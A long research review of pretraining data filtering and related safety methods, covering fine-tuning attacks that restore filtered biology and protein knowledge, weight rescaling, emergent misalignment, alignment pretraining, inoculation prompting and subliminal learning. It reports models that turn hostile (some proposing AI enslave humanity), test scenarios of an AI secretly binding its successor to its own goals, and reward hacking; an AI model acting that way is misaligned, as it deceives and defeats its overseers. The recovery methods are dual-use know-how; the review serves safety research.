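EleutherAI trained one model with a "strong" filter, which removed every document the keywords flagged, and another with a "weak" filter. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it removed a flagged document only if the classifier also flagged it. In that final stage, the weak filter removed 5.0% of documents and the strong filter removed 9.4%.

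A model can score 46% on the WMDP questions by always choosing the longest answer, so the original scores don't reliably measure knowledge. EleutherAI therefore discarded the 405 (of 1,273) biology questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. It also used a harder format, in which the model rates each possible answer separately without seeing the others.

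On the 868 remaining multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered model 34.7% and the weakly filtered model 33.9%. In the harder format, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered models scored at about chance. The weak filter lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only one point. But even the unfiltered model scored well below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used model of similar size, which scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions.

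EleutherAI then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers from the forget collection. WMDP's question writers had worked from these papers, so the attack data closely matched the test. For comparison, EleutherAI applied circuit breaking, which disrupts activations on forget text, to unfiltered models and ran the same attack on them.

The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of fine-tuning. The filtered models improved more slowly, and EleutherAI still found them "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered baseline at the end. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a summary by one of the project's two lead researchers, describes them as "still well below the no-filtering baseline".

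This leaves some doubt about how far the filtered models had recovered. EleutherAI gives the final accuracies only as curves and reports that fine-tuning improved all the models, presumably including the unfiltered baseline. A filtered model could therefore remain behind the fine-tuned baseline and still have regained the 43.2% that the baseline scored before fine-tuning. The experiment shows that filtering withstands much more fine-tuning than circuit breaking does, but it doesn't establish how much fine-tuning is needed to restore the removed knowledge.

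EleutherAI calls the result resistance rather than robustness because it expects that enough good data would overcome the filter. Computing power is not a major obstacle, since someone who can run 100 steps can probably run a few thousand more. Data may be an obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, even though they are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. But once such a collection exists, later attackers can reuse it.

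### Harmless text and open books

EleutherAI repeated the fine-tuning with Wikipedia articles instead of the biology papers. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Since Wikipedia articles on general subjects teach little about the WMDP questions, the models with circuit breaking must have kept most of the knowledge. An ordinary user who fine-tunes such a model on a company's documents could undo the circuit breaking by accident.

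Filtering has a different weakness, which EleutherAI tested with 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. They had lost the facts but could still read. (EleutherAI notes that a person who used a search tool to supply the text could also find it without the model.)

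Circuit breaking handles open-book questions better than filtering does, because it disrupts the model whenever it processes text on the subject, wherever the facts come from. Models with both defences resisted open-book questions, while models with filtering alone did not. Using both also gave more protection against prompts containing worked examples and against direct manipulation of activations, but little or no extra resistance to fine-tuning. When EleutherAI combined fine-tuning with open-book questions, none of the defences worked.

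EleutherAI also tried adding false information to the training data. It had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions but often raised scores on the other tests. EleutherAI suspects that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

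### Protein models for less than 80 dollars

Filtering is also a common safeguard for biological models, which learn from protein or genome sequences rather than text. ESM3-open, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, were trained without large sets of viral data. Researchers outside the Evo 2 team have improved the model's abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing viral genomes, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can say how much of the lost ability they restored.

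Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained the missing reference models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They used the ESM-2 design, in which a model learns to predict hidden amino acids in a protein much as BERT predicts hidden words. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of the database's entries.

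Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected other proteins. The damage grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had found for medicine. Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table gives the computation needed to restore prediction of hidden amino acids, in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations). The values are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

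| Parameters | Computing power for full recovery |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 |

For a model with 3 billion parameters, this fine-tuning costs between $47 and $79 in processor rental. It uses roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the computation used for pretraining, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Recovering the ability to predict the effects of mutations took less computation, at 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs.

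The compute needed for recovery rises with model size partly because larger models need more operations per token. Larger models also started further behind, which more than cancelled their faster learning, so the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery rose with size. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite trend. Maiwald and colleagues think the compute needed could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model per setting, so the exact rate of increase is uncertain.

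The compute needed for recovery also varied between groups of viruses. In the model with 650 million parameters, some groups had recovered by the first test, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs, while the slowest needed over 4 exaFLOPs. Recovery slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins, but by less than a tenth as much as it improved predictions for viral ones.

The measured recovery also depends on whether the unfiltered reference model is fine-tuned. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which a filter would allow. The correlation between the filtered model's predictions for viral proteins and the measured values rose from 0.141 to 0.214. Compared with the unfiltered model before fine-tuning, this closed 63% of the gap and left about 0.04. But fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, and the gap between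 the two fine-tuned models was 0.091.

A similar ambiguity may explain a disagreement about *Deep Ignorance*. Maiwald and colleagues say it shows that up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning recover the lost performance, but EleutherAI reports that the filtered models still performed worse. Both could be right if the filtered models reached the unfiltered model's original score but not its score after the same fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost about $50 for an attacker who already had the data.

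Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that both fine-tuning and probing can get around data filtering in biological models. The probing result suggests that some of the relevant information is present before any fine-tuning.

### Training against medicine during pretraining

Filtering removes text on the forget domain but gives the model no training signal against learning the subject from other sources. Glarou and Jaggi added such a signal in DETER, using medicine as the forget domain. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, and pretrained the model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which changes the weights to make the model worse at predicting that text.

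Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted new ones as accurately as an unfiltered model of the same size did. To avoid underestimating an attacker, they used whichever learning rate and schedule needed the fewest tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens to recover after filtering | After filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 |
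| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Suppression did little harm elsewhere. In the largest model, loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than without any filter. Loss on the correct answers to biology questions was 0.59 higher, compared with 0.44 after filtering alone.

The growing ratio is encouraging, but it comes from only one pretraining run per setting, and the largest model used a weaker form of suppression than the others. The absolute amounts are also tiny, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining text. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model scored below the document-filtered model until the end of the attack, but by then it was level with the token-filtered model, so its advantage over token filtering depends on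 the measure.

A model's performance before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it needs to recover. Training algorithms keep running averages of recent gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for pretraining and suppression. In one test with 224 million parameters, sharing one set of averages tripled the increase in loss on medical articles, from 8.1 to 25.2. But the model with shared averages needed only 2.5 times as many tokens to recover as a filtered model, compared with 3.4 times when the averages were separate. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

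### Why the figures differ so widely

The table compares these results with those of the weakly filtered model from *Beyond Data Filtering*, the paper that introduced SGTM. The protein model's token count is an estimate based on the amount of computation used, and each of its tokens is one amino acid.

| Study | Model | Test of recovery | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | 1.03 billion parameters, text | Loss on medical articles | 0.10 million |
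| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1.03 billion, text | Loss on medical articles | 2.09 million |
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | 254 million, text | Loss on biology articles | 85 million |
| EleutherAI | 6.9 billion, text | Accuracy on biology questions | Still behind the baseline after 305 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, proteins | Loss on viral proteins | About 800 million to 1.3 billion |

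No study has varied the relevant factors one at a time, so any explanation of these differences is an inference, though part of the explanation follows from simple arithmetic.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, recovery took 325 steps of about 260,000 biology tokens each. Maiwald and colleagues used steps of about the same size and tested their models only every 500 steps. A single step in either experiment used more text than Glarou and Jaggi's whole attack on the filtered model, so neither experiment could have detected recovery after 100,000 tokens. Larger steps use more tokens but don't necessarily teach the model proportionately more, so the attackers' settings probably explain part of the difference in how many tokens recovery took.

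The reference models also received very different amounts of training for their size. Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on about 20 tokens per parameter, EleutherAI used 80, and Maiwald and colleagues used about 105. A reference model with little training in the forget domain should be an easier standard to match.

Filtered protein models probably also have more to learn from fine-tuning than filtered language models do. A filtered language model can build on the English and biology it has already learned, but Maiwald and colleagues found that their protein models needed data from a viral family to predict that family well, and didn't readily generalise from others.

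EleutherAI's result differs partly because EleutherAI measured answers to questions, and one paper may contain the answer to only one or two of them. That would explain why fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of closely matched text had less effect than the text-loss results might suggest.

The studies' results are closer when measured in dollars. The attacks on EleutherAI's models and on the largest protein model each cost less than $100 in computing power. EleutherAI compared filtering with other safeguards, which failed much sooner, and concluded that it resists tampering. Maiwald and colleagues compared it with what an attacker can afford and concluded that it isn't durable.

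### Relearning in one step with nothing left

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that fine-tuning can restore knowledge quickly even after all of it has been removed. Slow recovery also does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

Suppose the input X is +1 or −1 equally often, the correct answer equals X, and the model outputs aX, where a is its only weight. The developer releases the model with a = 0. Its output is always 0, so no probe could predict the answer from it better than chance. Inspecting the weight doesn't help either, because a would be 0 whatever the correct answers were.

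Now someone fine-tunes the model. With squared error, the loss is

½(a − 1)²

and its gradient is a − 1, which equals −1 at the start. One step of size 1 changes a from 0 to 1, and the model is perfect.

Relearning is this fast because the input already contains the answer in a usable form, and the model only has to learn to use it. A language model filtered for virology may also relearn quickly if its general biology knowledge supplies most of the features it needs. This doesn't apply to isolated facts, such as the dates in Deeb and Roger's test. If such facts are gone from the model, an attacker has to supply each one, so removing information still gives some protection.

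A small change to the example shows how widely recovery can vary when no information remains. If the output is abX, with weights a and b, then (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) both give an output of 0. One step from (0, 1) reaches a perfect model, but ordinary training never moves the weights from (0, 0) because both gradients are zero there.

Training can also hide the effect of information without removing any of it. In another of Rosati and colleagues' examples, a model with one weight trains on a secret label, +1 or −1, and then on harmless examples labeled 0. If each step moves the weight halfway to the current label, nine harmless examples leave it at about +0.001 or −0.001. The model's predictions are then almost the same as if it had never trained on the secret label, but the sign of the weight still reveals which label it was.

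### The same outputs at a different speed

The two-weight model also shows how to change the amount of fine-tuning needed for recovery without changing the model's behavior. Multiplying a by a number and dividing b by the same number leaves the product, and therefore every output, unchanged. If fine-tuning starts from (0, 0.1) instead of (0, 1), the first step moves a to only 0.1 and the product to 0.01. Relearning is much slower, though an attacker could cancel the effect by taking steps 100 times as large.

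Large language models can also be rescaled without changing their output. An attention head selects which earlier words to use by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Scaling one set up and the other down by the same factor leaves their product the same, but it changes how fast training adjusts each set.

Rosati and colleagues applied this rescaling to EleutherAI's unfiltered and strongly filtered models. They then fine-tuned all versions on WMDP biology questions with the same learning rate, and kept 100 questions for testing. The table gives averages over three runs.

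| Model | Steps to 60% on training questions (median) | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled for speed | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to slow it | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, rescaling eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage. It also made an unfiltered model, which had lost no knowledge, relearn more slowly than a filtered one. On the test questions, rescaling closed more than half of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The remaining 6 points could be due to chance, since there were 100 test questions and three runs.

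Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is only an artefact of how the weights are scaled, which goes further than their evidence. Their attack ran for 293 steps and used 1,172 questions from the benchmark. EleutherAI's ran for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers and used the questions only for testing. The shorter attack may mostly teach a model how to answer this type of question. The shorter attack also used the full benchmark, including questions that EleutherAI had discarded as guessable. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on that version, slightly more than the filtered model's 45.3% after fine-tuning. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues do limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget.

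Rosati and colleagues rescaled the filtered model to speed it up, but rescaled the unfiltered model only to slow it down. By their own argument, a fair test should compare both models at their fastest, and speeding up the unfiltered model might have brought back part of the gap. Unlike Glarou and Jaggi, they also didn't choose the best learning rate for each model. A better rate might have removed some of the filtered model's disadvantage without any rescaling.

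Their general point still holds, and a smaller experiment supports it. They trained a small version of BERT to sort news articles into four topics, then made it unlearn the distinction between two of them. Linear probes on its last layer recovered less about that distinction than probes on a network with random weights. The model needed 252 steps on average to relearn the distinction, while the random network had not learned it after 1,000. But a copy of BERT that had never been trained on the news articles needed only 75. Judged by recovery time alone, the unlearned model would appear to retain less about the distinction than a model that had never learned it. The comparison is imperfect, because the copy was also much worse at the other two topics. When Rosati and colleagues rescaled one of the unlearned models, its recovery time fell from 280 steps to 25, with no change in its outputs.

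DETER's twentyfold gain may therefore mean that suppression left less medical knowledge in the model, or that it made the weights respond more slowly to medical text. Glarou and Jaggi do not establish which. Their search over learning rates makes a simple difference in scale a less likely explanation, but they did not test rescaled versions of their models. If slower response explains much of the gain, an attacker might recover the knowledge with far fewer than 2.09 million tokens by rescaling the model.

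## Changing dispositions through training data

A tendency to deceive people is harder to filter out of training data than a topic such as virology, because it has no subject matter to search for. A model can learn the tendency from many examples of behaviour that never state it and may each look harmless alone. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning on answers that were appropriate in their original context still led models to give some unsafe, discriminatory or privacy-violating answers. A filter that checks one example at a time has little chance of catching such data.

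### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, such as giving advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones or ones hostile to people, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. Some of these answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

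Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Other kinds of data also cause it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts asked in advance failed to predict this effect. It also found that a model can learn to behave badly in only one field, but that behaving badly everywhere is a more stable and efficient solution. The model's earlier training also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is uneven across questions, and that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well it would answer each question afterwards.

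A filter that targets a disposition therefore has to predict how a model will generalise from the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a forecaster to identify the training examples likely to cause misalignment. On 1,000 ordinary chat conversations that had all passed content moderation, removing those examples led to the least added misalignment in all four models, though an ordinary classifier did equally well on one. Discarding a random half of the data gave the worst result on three of the four.

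### Four models that read different things about AI

Pretraining data contain a lot of text about AI, from science fiction to research on deceptive models. A model told to act as an AI assistant might use that text to predict how an assistant behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this idea self-fulfilling misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* tests it by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a stage called midtraining.

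Tice and colleagues trained the first model, the baseline, on unfiltered text. For the second, they removed documents that matched a list of terms. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", were enough to flag a document on their own, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The list flagged 9.3% of the web documents, including many harmless ones, because the researchers preferred removing too much to missing text about misbehaving AI. They replaced the flagged documents with repeats of unflagged ones.

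The remaining two models used the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. The AI systems in one model's documents chose a harmful action in high-stakes situations, while those in the other's chose an acceptable one. The documents included news articles, research papers, lectures and stories.

To test the models, Tice and colleagues had a language model write 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. Of the questions, 2,671 drew on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. The other 1,503 drew on a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them.

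The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. It adds a model trained on both filtered data and the aligned documents. The last two columns give results after post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant), with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Articles | Textbook | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
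|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned examples | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Unfiltered, with aligned examples | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Filtered, with aligned examples | 4% | 4% | 7% | 6% |

Aligned examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. Before post-training, the misaligned examples made no difference on those questions.

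A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned option 50% of the time, since Tice and colleagues presented every question with the options in both orders. The baseline's 45% is weak evidence of a preference either way, and the 51% after adding misaligned examples could come from a model with no preference. But when the researchers added misaligned documents only in the last 1% of training, the model chose the misaligned option 73% of the time on the article questions, too often to be explained by guessing.

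Post-training on about two million conversations, and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned examples throughout pretraining ended up better aligned than the baseline. But the model trained on them only late in training still had a misalignment rate of about 42% after post-training.

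Post-training did not always help. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned examples rose from 9% to 13% on the article questions after post-training. Tice and colleagues suspect this happened because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about users misusing the model, while the questions were about an AI deceiving people or seeking power.

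Developers may not need to retrain a model from scratch. Adding aligned documents to an existing model in a short final stage, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, gave 1% on the article questions before post-training and 9% afterwards. Models trained with aligned documents averaged two to four points lower on seven capability tests than models trained without them. Each setting was run only once, so some of that difference may be chance.

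### What the multiple-choice test leaves open

Answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and these models were too small for realistic tests on long tasks. The questions also have obvious right answers. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Tice and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions measure obvious misalignment. The result also means that a capable model with bad intentions could get a perfect score by hiding them.

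The textbook questions help check for memorisation, but the same language model wrote both sets in the same format. A test from a different source, with open-ended answers, would give stronger evidence of a general disposition. On a standard set of personality questions, the aligned documents lowered some undesirable traits before post-training but barely changed general ones such as agreeableness.

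A model can also get a low score without these documents. OLMo 2 7B, another group's model of about the same size, chose the misaligned option on 8% of the article questions after its own post-training, when given the same instruction. Its training differed in many other ways, so this result doesn't show that the aligned documents were unnecessary.

The effect of the aligned documents survived some further training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 730 million tokens of programming conversations and multiple-choice questions, and the rates stayed close to their earlier levels. But after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four main models showed emergent misalignment, and no kind of pretraining was consistently better than the others. The aligned documents had changed the models' default behavior, but apparently had not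 made it more resistant to narrow fine-tuning.

### Why good examples did more than a filter

Filtering virology out of the training data succeeds if the model can't answer virology questions. A disposition is different because the model has to do something in every situation. Even if it has never read about an AI that could avoid being shut down, it must still respond when a prompt describes one. Filtering removes some bad examples, but the response then depends on what the model learned from other text. Erasing toxicity had a similar problem, since making toxicity unreadable in the representation does not make a text non-toxic.

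The synthetic documents fill this gap. Many describe an AI that considers a harmful action, rejects it and explains why, so they give the model both information about the harmful option and a reason not to choose it. The filtered model was trained on almost no text about such decisions, and its answers to some of the personality questions were closer to random than the baseline's. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

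However, the comparison gives the added examples an advantage, because the researchers wrote thousands of documents for each article question, while the filter removed a broad mixture of text that included a report on a robot for finding land mines. Adding fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, worked much less well than adding the targeted documents. This could be because much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, or because the stories had less in common with the test. The experiment is therefore better evidence for showing a model what to do in specific situations than for giving it favourable stories about AI in general.

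Filtering added little once the aligned documents were in the data. With the usual instruction, it lowered the rate after post-training from 9% to 7% on the article questions. Without that instruction, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one, at 16% compared with 13%.

### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to correct

Removing bad examples can make later correction harder. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model with about 1 billion parameters on the same amount of clean web text. They added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training data.

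They expected that a model with little toxic text would represent toxicity poorly. A network with more concepts to represent than dimensions has to let their directions overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as

max |v · vⱼ|

where v is the concept's direction, vⱼ is the direction of any other concept, and all directions have length 1. If the entanglement is 0, one can change the concept without moving the representation along any other concept's direction. If it is close to 1, changing it also changes something else. In a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, rare features were more entangled than common ones, and became less so as they appeared more often.

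Adding 4chan text to the language models' training data raised the accuracy of linear probes for toxicity by only about one percentage point on average, but it had a larger effect on correction. The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10% toxic text. The toxicity score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means that the correction made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Steering means shifting the activations away from toxicity while the model generates text.

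| Correction | Toxicity, clean data | Loss | Toxicity, 10% toxic data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

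The model trained on toxic text was more toxic before correction and less toxic after every correction in the table. Strong steering also damaged it more, so a fair comparison requires rows with similar losses. Its advantage was large at a loss of about 2.65, and at about 2.85 its toxicity was 8.2, compared with 19.8 for the model trained without toxic data. But on a second set of prompts, the same two models scored 14.3 and 13.3, so the advantage disappeared.

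Under steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data was 4chan text, and it rose with larger shares. Adding toxic data made little difference with ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, lowering toxicity only from 39.3 to 37.6.

This could explain why Tice and colleagues' model trained with misaligned examples did well after post-training, as they suggest. It doesn't explain why the same kind of examples had the opposite effect when they came late in training. Also, if someone removes the correction, the underlying model is more toxic than one trained on clean text. Li and colleagues found that strong steering withstood adversarial prompts somewhat better in the model trained with toxic data, but they didn't test fine-tuning that aims to restore toxicity. Their result is therefore a poor reason to leave weapons knowledge in the pretraining data of a model whose weights will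 be public.

### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes a developer can't remove the bad examples because they also teach something useful. Inoculation prompting keeps the examples and changes their prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the training examples of insecure code came with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The developer then uses the model without that instruction. Models trained this way did not show emergent misalignment under ordinary prompts.

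A likely reason is that the instruction already makes the behaviour probable. Training a language model to predict a word raises the word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a flawed line of code has a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt and 90% under an instruction to be malicious. The increase in its score is then proportional to 0.99 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so training with the instruction should change the model's general character less.

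If this is right, an instruction that brings out the behaviour more strongly should protect better. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that Wichers and colleagues found such a correlation. It also shows that, in practice, many instructions fail to bring out the behaviour at all, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

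Some prompts can still bring out the behaviour after inoculation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, telling the model "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. So did prompts that mentioned writing code, even "You write secure code". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) measured a similar effect in models that had learned from fine-tuning to identify as Adolf Hitler. One inoculation prompt asked for the answers a well-known person from the 20th century might have given. Without a system prompt, none of the inoculated models identified as Hitler, and they gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt, 90% of answers identified the model as Hitler. Some other prompts raised the rate of misaligned answers to 13%.

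*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when the activations it produces are closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt. Similarity between activations predicted this better than similarity between the prompts' texts. Developers could compare activations to search for risky prompts, but only if they know the inoculation prompt.

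Moving the inoculation to an earlier stage of training has not solved the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented "quarantine" token in the prompts that accompany risky advice. The resulting model had a misalignment rate of 21% by default, which rose to 51% when the prompt mentioned quarantine, 43% when it mentioned a simulation and 38% when it mentioned a sandbox. The last two increases are a particular problem because developers often test models in sandboxes and simulations, and users may mention them innocently.

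Inoculation shows that the meaning of an example depends on what surrounds it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a related effect with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by cheating on the task. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that learning to cheat caused broader misalignment. Ordinary alignment training fixed this on chat-like prompts but not on tasks where the model acts as an agent. Training on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour eliminated the broader misalignment.

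### Subliminal learning

In the cases so far, a careful reader could see the bad advice, flawed code or toxic language in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a disposition can also pass between models through data with no visible connection to it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls" and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

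Training on numbers generated by a teacher model can strongly shift a student model's preferences. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B chose the cat 3.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 2.9% after training on numbers from a teacher with no preference, and 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. Harmful dispositions can be transferred in the same way. Nature Asia reports that students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with negative associations.

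A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this is possible. Suppose its output on number tasks is a + b, its fondness for owls is a, and both weights start at 0. The teacher's training raises a to 1, so its output on number tasks also becomes 1. A student that starts with the same weights then learns to match that output. The error depends equally on both weights, so gradient descent raises each to 0.5, which gives the student half of the teacher's fondness for owls even though it trained only on numbers.

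Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument generalises this. Let d be a small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about Jd. With squared error, one small training step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd, and

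d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's change was a gradient step that strengthened the trait, the student's step can't weaken it, to a first approximation. The argument needs teacher and student to start from the same weights. In another model, fondness for owls might depend on a third weight that number tasks don't use, and matching the teacher's numbers would leave it unchanged.

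Cloud and colleagues found transfer mainly between copies of the same model, but later experiments show that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models that differed in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and measured how much the animal's probability typically rose among those students.

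| What teacher and student share | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four counts are far above chance, but transfer is much weaker between models that started differently. A few pairs are exceptions. The largest increase between models that shared neither property was 61 points.

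Researchers have disagreed about how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded that it depends on fine-tuning with low-rank adapters of a suitable size, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and instead found that smaller adapters almost always transferred more. With 25,800 number lists, the student trained with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights. But penalties that kept the weights small also strengthened transfer, as did more data, and with enough data transfer occurred even without adapters. Tang and colleagues also observed it without adapters. The effect is evidently not an artefact of one method, although common training choices affect it greatly.

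Nief and colleagues' finding that an acquired trait can depend on context matters more in practice, because a test run in a different context from training could miss the trait, as it could after inoculation. One student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt named the wolf in 50% of answers under that prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9%.

### Filtering data that another model wrote

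Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, so subliminal learning limits what content filters can achieve. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models that preferred dolphins wrote faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Student models trained on these paraphrases acquired the preference about as strongly when the text contradicted it (18.1 points) as when the text was unrelated (19.1 points), so filtering out favourable mentions of dolphins would not have helped.

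*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested whether filtering stops misalignment itself from passing from a teacher model to a student. The student wrote text and was trained to match a misaligned teacher's predictions on it. Another language model removed the 15% to 20% of samples that were misaligned or incoherent. The Llama student was misaligned 39.6% of the time with the filter and 39.3% without it, and results for two other models were similar. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that data attribution, which tries to trace a behaviour to particular training examples, isn't a dependable solution either.

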